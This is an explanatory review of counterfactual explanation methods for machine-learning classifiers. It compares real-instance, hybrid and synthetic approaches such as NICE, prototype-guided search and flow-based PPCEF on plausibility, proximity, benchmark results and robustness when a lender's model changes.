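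Constructing new points doesn't entirely remove the privacy risk. Babaei and Wang (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, treat counterfactuals as a kind of synthetic data, since they too are realistic substitutes for training data. They found that existing attacks on synthetic data, which infer whether a particular person's record was in the training set, also succeed against counterfactuals. To protect the person asking, *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) proposes ways for her to retrieve a nearest counterfactual without disclosing her profile to the lender.

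### Reusing native counterfactuals

Explanations based on real cases also tend to be long, because two people usually differ in many ways. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual "good" only if it changes at most two features. They base this limit on experiments in which people learned unfamiliar categories more easily when items differed in a single feature, but acknowledge that nobody had tested the limit for explanations.

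Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, call a counterfactual that already exists in the data *native*. Their example is an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man who weighs 80 kg has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over. His native counterfactual is a man in the data who was under the limit and differs only in taking an hour and a half to drink the six units.

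Good native counterfactuals are scarce. Keane and Smyth compared cases from different classes in 20 well-known datasets. In 19 of them, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in at most two features. In the other, the blood alcohol data, 1.5% did. In most of the datasets, more than 99% of pairs differed in at least five features.

Good native counterfactuals are scarce largely because few pairs of cases differ in only one or two features. If cases have 15 independent yes-or-no features, and two random cases agree on each feature half the time, only 0.4% of pairs differ in two or fewer. Numeric features make exact matches rarer still. However, each person needs only one suitable partner, so finding one is easier than the share of pairs suggests. If 1% of pairs qualified and the other class had 300 cases, each person would have three suitable partners on average. Even so, when Keane and Smyth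 treated values within 1–2% of each other as equal, only about 11% of cases in five datasets had a good native counterfactual.

Their method reuses the few good pairs as templates for everyone else:

1. Find the good pair whose first member is most similar to the query.
2. Keep the query's own values for the features on which the pair agrees. Copy the one or two remaining values from the pair's second member.
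3. Check whether the model's prediction changes.
4. If it doesn't, try values for those same one or two features from the query's nearest neighbours in the target class, one neighbour at a time.

For another drinker similar to the man in the example, the method would keep his weight and number of drinks the same and copy the longer drinking time. It can fail because step 4 changes only the features that the template changed. If the second drinker has drunk so much that no drinking time in the data would put him under the limit, the search runs out of neighbours without finding a counterfactual.

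Smyth and Keane reduce such failures by using the k most similar pairs, which may change different features. When there are more than two classes, they also make the check in step 3 stricter by requiring the prediction to match the class of the case that supplied the new values. The earlier method accepted any change of class.

### NICE step by step

NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, copies as many features as it needs, so it never has to give up. They consider this essential where someone must explain every decision, as US lenders must for credit refusals. The method first looks for the nearest unlike neighbour, using a distance that handles both numbers and categories. For feature k,

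$$d_k(a,b) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is categorical and } a_k = b_k \\ 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is categorical and } a_k \neq b_k \\ \dfrac{|a_k - b_k|}{\text{range of } k} & \text{if } k \text{ is numeric} \end{cases}$$

The total distance is the sum over the features. Each feature contributes at most 1 for cases within the training range.

Unlike the What-If Tool, NICE uses only neighbours that the model classified correctly, so it excludes an applicant whom the model approved but who defaulted. The simplest version of NICE returns the neighbour unchanged. The other versions copy the neighbour's values into the original input one feature at a time. In each round, they try every feature that still differs, keep the change with the highest reward, and stop when the prediction changes.

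There are three reward functions. The sparsity reward is the improvement in the model's score. The proximity reward divides this improvement by the added distance, and the plausibility reward multiplies it by the reduction in an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Suppose a 22-year-old has spent one year in her job and earns £25,000. Her nearest unlike neighbour is 45, has spent 20 years in his job and earns £40,000. The model gives her a score of −0.6 and approves anyone who scores above zero. Suppose each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, and that ages span 72 years, job lengths 40 years and incomes £100,000. The table shows the first round, with invented values for the reconstruction error.

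| Copied feature | Rise in score | Added distance | Rise in reconstruction error | Sparsity reward | Proximity reward | Plausibility reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 1.47 | −0.35 |
| Income | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.67 | −0.02 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The sparsity version copies the years in the job, which raises the score to 0.1, and stops. The proximity version copies the income first and then the years in the job.

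Both versions must terminate because each round removes one difference. If the prediction hasn't changed earlier, the last round produces the neighbour, which the model assigns to another class. In the running example, starting from the applicant at (1,1), the search would first produce (4,1) or (1,4), which the model still refuses, and then Q. With m differing features, NICE evaluates at most m(m + 1)/2 candidates. The search is guaranteed to find a counterfactual only if the data contain a correctly classified case of another class and every feature may be copied. If the lender forbids changes to birthplace, the search may never reach the neighbour.

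### Why a mixture of two real cases can be unrealistic

In the example, the sparsity and proximity versions both return the impossible 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, even though the two people in the mixture are ordinary.

Smyth and Keane call counterfactuals *endogenous* if all their feature values come from real cases, and *exogenous* if some may not, such as a recommendation that a house should have 2.32 bedrooms. They consider tests for out-of-distribution points irrelevant to their endogenous method. This is too optimistic, because copying real values rules out 2.32 bedrooms but not impossible combinations of them. Keane and Smyth's templates help somewhat, because they change features that have changed together in real pairs, but the unchanged features come from a different case.

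Brughmans and colleagues expect a hybrid to have a higher reconstruction error than either of the real cases, and their plausibility reward is meant to limit this increase. In the example, the reward leads the method to copy the age first and then the years in the job. The result is a realistic applicant, a 45-year-old with 20 years in one job and an income of £25,000, but the 22-year-old would have to wait 23 years to reach that age.

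NICE still terminates with this formula, but the reward doesn't consistently favour plausible results. If every copy raises the reconstruction error, a bigger improvement in the score makes the reward more negative, so the search may choose a feature that barely helps. This is why it chose age first. A copy that lowers the score and raises the error even gets a positive reward, because both factors are negative.

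For time series such as heart recordings, a method can copy a whole segment instead of single values. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) describes Native Guide, which finds a similar series from another class and copies its most important segment into the original. Values within the segment still fit together, but the series may jump unnaturally where the segment begins or ends.

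### Prototype and autoencoder penalties

Synthetic methods can choose any value for a feature, so they can stay closer to the original than a hybrid, but they need another way to stay near the data. Van Looveren and Klaise add two penalties to the usual loss and distance terms:

$$\gamma\,\|x' - \mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2 + \theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x') - \mathrm{proto}_{y'}\|_2^2$$

The γ term is the reconstruction error. In the θ term, ENC is the autoencoder's encoder, which turns an input into its code, and the prototype is an average code for the target class:

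$$\mathrm{proto}_{y'} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{ENC}(x_k)$$

The average covers the K cases that the model predicts to be in class y′ and whose codes are nearest to the original's. The target can be the class with the nearest prototype or, as *DA-DGCEx* (2021) notes, a class the user chooses. Without an encoder, the method can use a nearby real case as the prototype.

These penalties pull the counterfactual towards the data but don't guarantee that it gets there. Suppose Q is the prototype in the running example, and the search minimises only the squared distance from (1,1) plus θ times the squared distance from Q. With θ = 1, the search stops at (2.5,2.5), which the model refuses. With θ = 2, it stops at P, which is valid but unlike any real applicant. With θ = 9, it reaches (3.7,3.7). The full objective also includes a loss term that favours validity, but the result still depends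 on the weights.

Artelt and Hammer make this objection and add that a good autoencoder is hard to train on little data. The combined objective can also have many local minima, so the search may not find the best solution. Brughmans and colleagues point out that tree-based models, which often perform best on tabular data, have no usable gradients, so the search must estimate slopes from many extra predictions.

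### Searching a latent space

Another approach is to search among the codes, in what researchers call the *latent space*, and turn the result back into an input. Joshi and colleagues did this in 2019 with a method known as REVISE, which uses a *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. A VAE encodes each input as a small cloud of possible codes, which encourages nearby codes to decode into similar inputs. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, describe the basic latent search as repeated steps of

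$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\, \ell\big(f(g(z)), y'\big)$$

where z is the code, g the decoder, ℓ the loss and η the step size. The search needs gradients from both the classifier and the decoder. Its result is always something the decoder can produce, which is useful only if the decoder produces realistic inputs.

The linear autoencoder from the running example has the same weakness in its decoder, although it isn't a VAE. All its outputs lie on the diagonal, so a search from (1,1) moves along the diagonal and stops just past (2.75,2.75), in the gap between the refused and accepted applicants. The autoencoder also reconstructs the applicant at (2,1) as (1.5,1.5), so some of the changes recommended to her would come from reconstruction error rather than the model's decision.

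Pegios and colleagues make it costly to cross such gaps. Their VAE's decoder outputs an average μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which they design to be small near the codes of training cases and large elsewhere. They then measure lengths in the latent space with the matrix

$$M(z) = J_\mu(z)^\top J_\mu(z) + J_\sigma(z)^\top J_\sigma(z)$$

Here J_μ describes how quickly the decoded input changes with the code, and J_σ describes how quickly the uncertainty changes. The matrix M makes the latent space curved, meaning the same change in a code can be short in one place and long in another. The search multiplies the gradient by the inverse of M, which turns the gradient away from directions in which the uncertainty changes sharply.

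In a test on an artificial curved sheet with a hole in the middle, the plain latent search strayed from the data, and a search with a normalizing flow went straight through the hole. The curved geometry discouraged both but can't rule them out. It also made the search slower. On census data, without a penalty for distance, the search using it had changed about 70% of predictions after 50 steps, compared with 99% for the plain search. It reached 97% after 150 steps.

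The method fixes the length of each step, so the matrix M affects only the direction. If the code is a single number, as in the running example, the search can only move up or down, so M makes no difference and the search would still stop in the gap.

### Density constraints and normalizing flows

To find a counterfactual that meets their minimum density δ, Artelt and Hammer fit a Gaussian mixture to the target class. A minimum density under the whole mixture gives a region of awkward shape, so they consider one component at a time and require

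$$(x' - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1} (x' - \mu_j) + c_j \le -2\log\delta$$

where c_j is a constant. This is the inside of an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. A program finds the nearest valid point in each ellipse and returns the closest of them.

A single Gaussian fitted to the four accepted applicants in the running example is centred on (4.5,4.5). With δ = 0.05, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1.13, and the point inside it nearest to (1,1) is about (3.7,3.7), which the model accepts.

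Each ellipse is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the distance and the model's approval condition are also convex, the program can efficiently find the best solution or establish that there is none. This works for linear models, and for decision trees handled one leaf at a time, but not for neural networks in general. Every result meets the threshold under the fitted mixture, because the mixture's density is at least as high as any one component's. The method can miss points that meet the threshold only when the densities of several components are added together. The guarantee depends on how well the mixture fits the data, and Wielopolski and colleagues object that Gaussians fit poorly when there are many features.

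Their own method, PPCEF, replaces the mixture with a normalizing flow. It minimises

$$d(x,x') + \lambda\big[\max(0.5 + \epsilon - f(x'), 0) + \max(\delta - \hat{p}(x' \mid y'), 0)\big]$$

where f(x′) is the predicted probability of the wanted class, and ε is a small margin. Each penalty disappears once its condition holds, so the search doesn't keep pushing for a more confident prediction or a higher density. Wachter and colleagues' squared penalty always leaves some shortfall, but this kind can reach the threshold exactly. In the earlier example where the score had to rise by 2, the best change is exactly 2 whenever λ is above 1.

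PPCEF trains the flow once, then starts from the original input and follows the gradient. It needs a differentiable classifier, and its search can stop before it meets both conditions, so someone still has to check the result. The published density penalty also barely changes far from the target class, so it does little to direct the search. For example, the density at (1,1) is about 3 × 10⁻²² under the Gaussian fitted to the accepted applicants. The logarithm of the density would have a usable slope there.

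Diffusion models generate an input by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, which a counterfactual method can steer towards the target class. Wielopolski and colleagues note that the diffusion methods they reviewed specialise in images and focus on sampling counterfactuals, without using density to control their plausibility. A realistic result therefore depends on how well the model has learned the data and on steering that doesn't push the image away from that data.

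## Real-instance and synthetic methods compared

A real-instance method can only choose among the cases in the data, so its counterfactuals are likely to be realistic but far from the original. A synthetic method can generate counterfactuals closer to the original, but they may lie where the data has no cases. Researchers have compared the two kinds since at least 2020, mostly in benchmarks that include their own methods.

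### The NICE benchmark

Brughmans and colleagues published a large early comparison in the paper that introduced NICE. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each of 40 tabular datasets, all with two classes and at least 500 cases. Ten algorithms then searched for a counterfactual for each model on 200 test cases per dataset, a total of 160,000 attempts.

Two of the algorithms, NICE(none) and the What-If Tool, return real cases. NICE(none) returns the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged. Four are hybrids. NICE(spars), NICE(prox) and NICE(plaus) use the sparsity, proximity and plausibility rewards respectively, and CBR is Keane and Smyth's template method. The remaining four construct new points. CFproto is Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, DiCE searches for a diverse set of counterfactuals, GeCo uses a genetic algorithm designed to make few changes, and SEDC replaces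 feature values with the average or most common value in the data.

For each test case, Brughmans and colleagues ranked the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) on each measure, then averaged the ranks. A Friedman test found that, on every measure, the averages differed by more than chance would explain. Under a Nemenyi test, two averages must differ by at least 0.151 for the difference to be significant. The table shows the results for the neural network. Coverage is the share of cases for which the algorithm found a valid counterfactual. The other columns are average ranks, so lower is better.

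| Algorithm | Type | Coverage | Distance to 5 nearest cases | Reconstruction error | IM1 | IM2 | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | real | 100% | 1.92 | 3.10 | 3.49 | 2.46 | 5.10 | 5.17 |
| What-If Tool | real | 100% | 1.96 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 2.54 | 5.34 | 5.33 |
| NICE(plaus) | hybrid | 100% | 2.76 | 3.27 | 3.89 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 3.33 |
| NICE(spars) | hybrid | 100% | 3.86 | 4.07 | 4.31 | 5.28 | 1.86 | 1.42 |
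| NICE(prox) | hybrid | 100% | 3.92 | 4.15 | 4.38 | 5.41 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| CBR | hybrid | 63% | 6.45 | 6.66 | 6.06 | 6.40 | 5.34 | 4.39 |
| SEDC | synthetic | 78% | 5.82 | 5.31 | 5.69 | 6.00 | 4.10 | 3.16 |
| DiCE | synthetic | 70% | 6.92 | 6.61 | 4.62 | 4.55 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| CFproto | synthetic | 77% | 6.02 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.56 | 4.08 | 5.35 |
| GeCo | synthetic | 49% | 5.76 | 6.09 | 5.76 | 5.39 | 7.95 | 7.43 |

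The two real-instance methods led on all four plausibility measures. Results for the random forest were similar. On distance to the five nearest cases, NICE(none) averaged 1.77 and NICE(plaus) 2.54, while no synthetic method did better than 5.60. Coverage was lower for every algorithm that could fail, from 72% for SEDC to 39% for GeCo.

CBR found counterfactuals for only 63% and 48% of cases because it changes at most two features. The benchmark used an earlier version of the method. Smyth and Keane had by then improved it by using more templates for each query, which raised coverage above 80% on all ten datasets in their own tests.

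### What realism costs

In the same table, NICE(none), which returns a real case, ranks first on every plausibility measure. Its counterfactuals lie further from the original, however, and its average ranks for proximity and sparsity are about 5. NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) are best on those two properties but clearly less plausible, and NICE(plaus) falls in between. Methods that rank well on proximity also tend to rank well on sparsity (rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.85), so in practice the choice is between those two and plausibility.

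Brughmans and colleagues show that more plausible counterfactuals can involve more changes, using the example of a woman from census data whose income the model predicts to be below $50,000. She is 52, works 60 hours a week in sales and has no capital gains. NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) change only her capital gains, raising them to $5,178. NICE(plaus) also makes her two years older, probably because people in the data with gains of that size tend to be older. NICE(none) returns a real woman of 54 who has the same $5,178 in capital gains but works 50 hours a week.

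The real case therefore requires three changes when one is enough. One of the extra changes is working ten fewer hours, which is strange advice for someone who wants a higher income. In nearly all the datasets that Keane and Smyth examined, more than 99% of pairs of real cases from different classes also differed in at least three features.

With the random forest, NICE(plaus) seems to avoid the trade-off only when plausibility is measured by reconstruction error, which it optimises. It matches NICE(none) on that measure, with average ranks of 2.88 and 2.91, and has a much better sparsity rank, 3.15 against 4.73. On the other three plausibility measures, NICE(none) is significantly better.

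### How the design affects the ranks

An algorithm that found no counterfactual received the worst rank for that case on every measure. About 30,000 of the 160,000 attempts failed, so the plausibility ranks partly reflect how often each algorithm found a counterfactual. Only five of the ten algorithms ever failed, and tied algorithms all received the best rank in their tie, so a failure counted as a rank between 6 and 10.

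This lets us set limits on each algorithm's average rank when it succeeded. With the neural network, CFproto's average rank of 6.02 for distance to the five nearest cases means it averaged between 4.8 and 6.0 on its successes. For DiCE the range is 5.6 to 7.3. Both still rank far behind the real cases, so failures don't explain the gap. GeCo failed so often that its range, 1.4 to 5.5, is too wide to tell whether its successful counterfactuals were realistic.

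Real cases also have an advantage because they can count as their own nearest neighbours and the autoencoder has already learned to reconstruct them. Brughmans and colleagues added other measures because they recognised that reconstruction error favours NICE(plaus), but distance to the nearest cases favours NICE(none) even more. This advantage can't explain the whole result, because the hybrid versions of NICE usually return new points and also rank well ahead of the synthetic methods on this measure.

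The hybrids may succeed partly because their counterfactuals stay close to the original instance, which is itself a real case. NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) are not designed for plausibility, yet they score better on all four plausibility measures than CFproto, which is.

The results also depend on which methods were compared. DiCE and SEDC aren't designed for plausibility, and CFproto was the only synthetic method that used an autoencoder to stay near the data. To treat all methods alike, Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE and CFproto without access to the models' gradients, so both estimated them from repeated predictions. DiCE averaged 34 minutes per counterfactual for the forests, compared with about two seconds for the slowest version of NICE.

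The significance threshold is also too generous. The Nemenyi test computes it as

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where k is the number of algorithms, N is the number of independent comparisons, and q is about 3.16 for ten algorithms at the 5% level. The reported 0.151 corresponds to N = 8,000, which treats every test case as independent. But the 200 cases from one dataset share the same model and training data. If the 40 datasets are the independent units, the threshold rises to 2.14. On distance to the five nearest cases, NICE(none) still beats every synthetic method by more than that, but its lead over NICE(plaus) is no longer significant. Nor is its lead over DiCE on IM1 or IM2.

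### Measures that disagree

Brughmans and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the choice of measure. The choice made little difference for proximity, where the correlations between ranks from four distance formulas were all above 0.9. The plausibility measures agreed much less, as the table shows.

| Pair of plausibility measures | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
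| Reconstruction error and distance to 5 nearest cases | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| IM2 and distance to 5 nearest cases | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| IM1 and IM2 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Reconstruction error and IM2 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| IM1 and distance to 5 nearest cases | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Reconstruction error and IM1 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Even these figures probably overstate the agreement, because a failed attempt receives the same poor rank on every measure, which raises all the correlations. Kareem and colleagues scored only counterfactuals that had reached their target, and on images they found a correlation close to zero between IM1 and similarity to the target class.

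With correlations this low, the ranking of the methods depends on the measure used. For the neural network, DiCE comes last of the ten on distance to the nearest cases but fourth on IM2. CFproto comes last on both IM1 and IM2, which its creators devised. The real cases lead on all four measures, so their advantage is more secure. A claim that one synthetic method produces more plausible counterfactuals than another needs support from several measures.

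Some papers avoid the problem by choosing a measure that suits their method. Markou and colleagues use the local outlier factor both to guide their search and to score its results. Smyth and Keane don't measure fit to the data. Their proxy for plausibility is the distance between the query and its counterfactual divided by the distance between the two cases in the template. Using more templates reduced this ratio to about a third, but the ratio measures proximity, so a hybrid that combined two people's features into an impossible applicant could score very well.

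### Smaller comparisons on tables and images

The software paper *counterfactuals* reports a benchmark that compares only valid counterfactuals, so failures do not affect the results. It tests the What-If Tool's method, NICE and MOC on six datasets and five kinds of model, with ten cases from each dataset. MOC, a synthetic method based on a genetic algorithm, minimises four quantities at once: the shortfall in the prediction, the distance from the original, the number of changes and the distance to real cases. It returns every candidate that no other candidate beats overall, so the user can choose between a near counterfactual and a realistic one.

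The real cases were closest to the training data but changed the most features and lay furthest from the originals. MOC did best on sparsity and proximity and worst on plausibility, and NICE generally came between the two. The NICE benchmark found the same trade-off, but the real cases again had an advantage, because the paper measures plausibility by distance to the nearest training cases. It acknowledges that real cases score well on this measure by design.

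The paper also combines the three properties into one score, the *hypervolume*, which grows as a method's counterfactuals cover more of the possible trade-offs between proximity, sparsity and plausibility. MOC had the highest hypervolume and NICE came a close second, while the real cases scored poorly on every dataset except one of tic-tac-toe positions. That dataset has only nine features, all categorical. MOC's narrow win is weak evidence, because its search ran until the hypervolume stopped improving. The package paper's first author also led the work that introduced MOC.

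In 2021, Delaney and colleagues compared real-instance and synthetic methods on images of handwritten digits from MNIST that a neural network had misclassified. Each method had to produce an image that the network would assign to the correct class. The three methods were retrieval of the nearest unlike neighbour, the prototype method, and a search like that of Wachter and colleagues.

The retrieved digits did best. With dropout on, the network gave them an average probability of about 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the prototype method's images, which were often blurry and ambiguous. The prototype images had an average trust score of 0.977, which suggests that many were closer to another class than to the one the network assigned them. The Wachter-style search often made changes too small to notice, and its images had almost the same trust scores as the misclassified originals.

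The probabilities are not fully independent evidence, because they come from the network whose decisions the counterfactuals are meant to explain. A network tends to be confident about images it was trained on, and a retrieved digit would normally come from the training set. A retrieved digit is also in someone else's handwriting, so it differs from the original all over and doesn't show which stroke caused the network's error. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this loss of sparsity and proximity, and add that retrieved images are often impractical when the pictures are poorly aligned or the data less varied.

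### Density-based generators since 2025

None of these comparisons included a method that searches for points of high density under a normalizing flow. Such a method could in principle find counterfactuals closer than real cases without losing plausibility. If the nearest real case in the target class is in a dense enough region, it is itself an allowed solution, so the best solution can't be further away. In the running example, the density-constrained search stopped at about (3.7,3.7), an L1 distance of 5.4 from the applicant, while the real case Q is 6 away.

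Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues (2025), in *HyConEx*, tested this on ten datasets. HyConEx is a neural network that outputs a prediction along with a counterfactual for every other class. It is trained to do this with the same density penalty as PPCEF, the flow-based method of Wielopolski and colleagues. Marszalek and colleagues also tested PPCEF and a case-based method that they attribute to Keane and Smyth. The table shows the results of these two methods on the seven datasets without categorical features.

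| Dataset | L1 distance, case-based | L1 distance, PPCEF | Log density, case-based | Log density, PPCEF | LOF, case-based | LOF, PPCEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.58 | 0.34 | 2.11 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.34 | −0.45 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Audit | 3.13 | 0.81 | 51.90 | 52.87 | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| HELOC | 3.52 | 0.46 | 32.27 | 34.93 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Blobs | 0.76 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 2.26 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
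| Digits | 15.45 | 6.55 | 53.65 | 55.98 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Wine | 3.56 | 1.96 | 7.25 | 7.38 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

On these numerical data, the density-based method, PPCEF, now matches the real-instance approach in plausibility. Its counterfactuals are closer to the original on all seven datasets and have a higher log density on six. The local outlier factor is a fairer test, because PPCEF optimises log density, and on that measure PPCEF does better on four datasets and worse on three. Plain searches for the nearest counterfactual still often produce implausible ones, but Babaei and Wang's 2026 statement that this is true of methods that alter the original is now too broad.

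Datasets with categorical features are harder. PPCEF changed the prediction in only 67% of cases on census data and 36% on Australian credit data. HyConEx changed it every time on both, but its local outlier factor on the census data was 1.26, compared with 1.00 for the case-based method. On German credit data, the case-based method had a log density of 18.8, against 8.5 for HyConEx and 4.7 for PPCEF. On the Australian data, both density-based methods beat the case-based method on log density and local outlier factor. Flows need continuous inputs, which may explain the difficulty, but methods that return real cases can also struggle with categorical features. *PAR* (2026) criticises FACE because FACE's kernel density estimate handles them poorly.

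The case-based method in this comparison may not represent real cases well. Keane and Smyth's method changes at most two features, but the version tested here averaged an L1 distance of 15.4 and a Euclidean distance of 3.0 on the digits. Those averages are possible only if some counterfactuals changed at least 27 of the 64 features. The share of its counterfactuals with above-median density was exactly 1 on three two-class datasets, one third on one three-class dataset and two thirds on another. A varied selection of real cases would exceed the median about half the time. These shares would arise if the method returned the same case for almost every instance in a class, which would also explain the long distances. A true nearest unlike neighbour might therefore have done better on proximity.

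The scores also do not carry over well from one paper to another. For a case-based method on Blobs, the three artificial clusters, Wielopolski and colleagues had reported a log density of −35.5 and a local outlier factor of 1.02. The table above gives 1.03 and 1.31, so the log density is much better and the outlier factor is worse, although the two papers used different classifiers and trained their flows separately.

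Marszalek and colleagues also trained versions of HyConEx with parts of the objective removed, which shows the trade-off within a single method. On HELOC, a set of credit records, a version with a distance penalty but no density penalty moved applicants an average L1 distance of 0.10, and 39% of its counterfactuals had above-median density. Adding the density penalty raised that share to 60% but quadrupled the distance to 0.42. The local outlier factor hardly changed, from 1.072 to 1.073, so by that measure the counterfactuals were no more plausible.

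The broader *CEL* benchmark of 2026 includes 14 methods and 18 datasets. It reports detailed results for seven methods that explain individual cases, tested on seven classification datasets and averaged over logistic regression and a neural network. PPCEF and C-CHVAE, which uses a variational autoencoder, had almost perfect validity and high log density. CADEX, a constrained search for adversarial examples, gave the closest counterfactuals, followed by those two. DiCE changed the fewest features. SACE, the case-based method, produced much more distant counterfactuals than the rest.

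CEL is less clear about which family is more plausible. Its results section highlights PPCEF and C-CHVAE for log density, but its conclusion says SACE adheres most strongly to the data manifold. Elsewhere the paper treats a low local outlier factor as the sign of such adherence, so the two statements probably rest on different measures. If so, CEL shows the same pattern as the earlier benchmarks, in which each family does better on the measure that suits it.

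The evidence in favour of density-based generators also comes from a small group of researchers. Oleksii Furman co-wrote the papers on PPCEF, HyConEx and CEL, and CEL scores plausibility with the type of flow that PPCEF searches. CEL's page on PyPI, the Python package index, labels PPCEF the "main contribution". This overlap doesn't make the results wrong, but a convincing test would need to use a measure that none of the compared methods optimises, and to remove each returned case from the data before scoring it.

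*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) tests which density signal best guides a search, comparing a learned density ratio for the target class with signals based on nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor. Penalising sparse regions generally raised validity, and the learned signal did so more reliably. It also needed less computation, because the alternatives look up neighbours at every step. The experiment measured validity, so it doesn't show that the resulting counterfactuals were more realistic.

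Privacy gives lenders a reason to prefer a synthetic method even if it is slightly less realistic. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* replaces FACE's chain of real people with a path through a learned density, so the applicant never sees another customer's record. An adjustable penalty sets how strongly the path avoids sparse regions. A higher penalty makes the path take longer detours to stay near the data.

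## The argument that plausible counterfactuals survive a change of model or data

A refused applicant may need months to follow a lender's advice, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. If the new model refuses the profile she has worked towards, her effort is wasted. Pawelczyk and colleagues argued in 2020 that plausible counterfactuals are less likely to fail in this way. The argument has three premises:

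1. Lenders replace their models, often before applicants have acted on the advice.
2. Models that fit the same data about equally well mostly agree where data are dense, and disagree mainly where data are sparse.
3. Implausible counterfactuals lie where data are sparse.

If all three hold, plausible counterfactuals should be more *robust to model change*, meaning they more often stay valid for the model that replaces the original.

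### Predictive multiplicity

The argument depends on *predictive multiplicity*, the existence of several models that fit the same data about equally well but disagree on individual cases. Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of cases if they make their mistakes on different cases. Pawelczyk and colleagues represent these models with an ε-level set, which contains every model of a given type whose training error rate is at most ε above a reference model's. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) uses the *Rashomon set*, which is defined the same way but with training loss instead of error rate.

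Multiplicity matters even if the lender never changes its model. A random seed may have determined which of several equally good models the lender uses, and an applicant could reasonably ask whether the advice would hold under the others.

Models tend to agree in dense regions because training penalises each error. A model that classifies a dense group of good borrowers as bad risks makes many errors, while its predictions for an empty region add no training errors. Hamman and colleagues illustrate this by retraining a neural network on two crescent-shaped clusters, changing only the random starting weights. The decision boundary moved a lot where there were few points, but predictions in the dense parts hardly changed.

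### Two replacement models

The lender in the running example accepts anyone whose two features sum to more than 5.5. Suppose it switches to one of two other rules that also classify all seven known applicants correctly. One requires a sum above 6.5. The other requires a sum above 5.5 and a first feature below 6.5.

| Candidate | Distance past the original boundary | Distance to nearest real case | Sum above 6.5 | Sum above 5.5 and first feature below 6.5 |
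|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (3,3) | 0.5 | 2 | refused | accepted |
| Q (4,4) | 2.5 | 0 | accepted | accepted |
| R (8,4) | 6.5 | 3 | accepted | refused |

P lies just past the boundary, so it fails when the boundary shifts slightly. R is far past the boundary, so a slight shift doesn't affect it, but it fails when the new model treats the empty region beyond the data differently. Distance from the boundary and closeness to the data protect against different changes, and only Q has both.

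Any rule of the form "sum above t" classifies the seven applicants correctly if t is between 3 and 8. If the new threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, P survives 60% of the time. The point at (3.7,3.7), which the density-constrained search found earlier, survives 88% of the time, and Q and R always survive. A search that required validity for every such threshold but ignored plausibility could return (7.1,1). This point requires about as large a change as Q, but it is unlike anyone in the data, and the rule that limits the first feature would reject it.

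Q's safety partly follows from how the example is set up. Q is one of the seven applicants, so any model that classifies all seven correctly has to accept it. Real models make mistakes, however. A rule that requires a sum above 8.5 classifies six of the seven correctly but refuses Q. Because Q is the nearest accepted case for all three refused applicants, this one error invalidates the advice to all of them. A model with a low error rate on the training data can therefore still invalidate many counterfactuals.

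### Where the premises fail

A region can be dense because both classes are common there. Ganesh and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, robustness depends on how strongly favourable outcomes dominate at a point. They measure this dominance as

$$\eta(x) = \mathcal{L}(f_0) - \mathcal{L}(f_1)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, f₀ refuses x, f₁ accepts it, and the two models are otherwise identical. The larger η is, the larger the share of models in the Rashomon set that accept x, until all of them do.

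Suppose 1,000 past applicants had one profile and 510 of them repaid, while 100 had another and 90 of them repaid. If the loss is the number of errors, η is 20 for the common profile and 80 for the rarer one. A lender that accepts any model with up to 50 more errors than the best possible one might refuse the common profile but would never refuse the rarer one. Yet the common profile is denser, both overall and among people who repaid. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* warns that overall density is not enough and uses density within the target class, but density within the target class would also favour the less robust profile here.

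The theorem assumes that the models can produce any labelling of the training cases. If this is taken literally and the loss is computed on those cases, η is zero wherever there is no training case, so exactly half of the models accept any such point. P, R and a point right next to Q would then all be equally risky. Closeness to the data helps only if a model usually makes similar predictions for nearby points. Most models do so in practice, but this is a further assumption.

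Overlap between classes also undermines the premise that the nearest counterfactual lies in a sparse region. On the HELOC credit records, the seven kinds of classifier tested in the density-guided paper averaged only 71% accuracy. When classes are this hard to separate, the decision boundary probably runs through well-populated regions. A counterfactual just past it can be plausible and still fail after a small change to the model or data.

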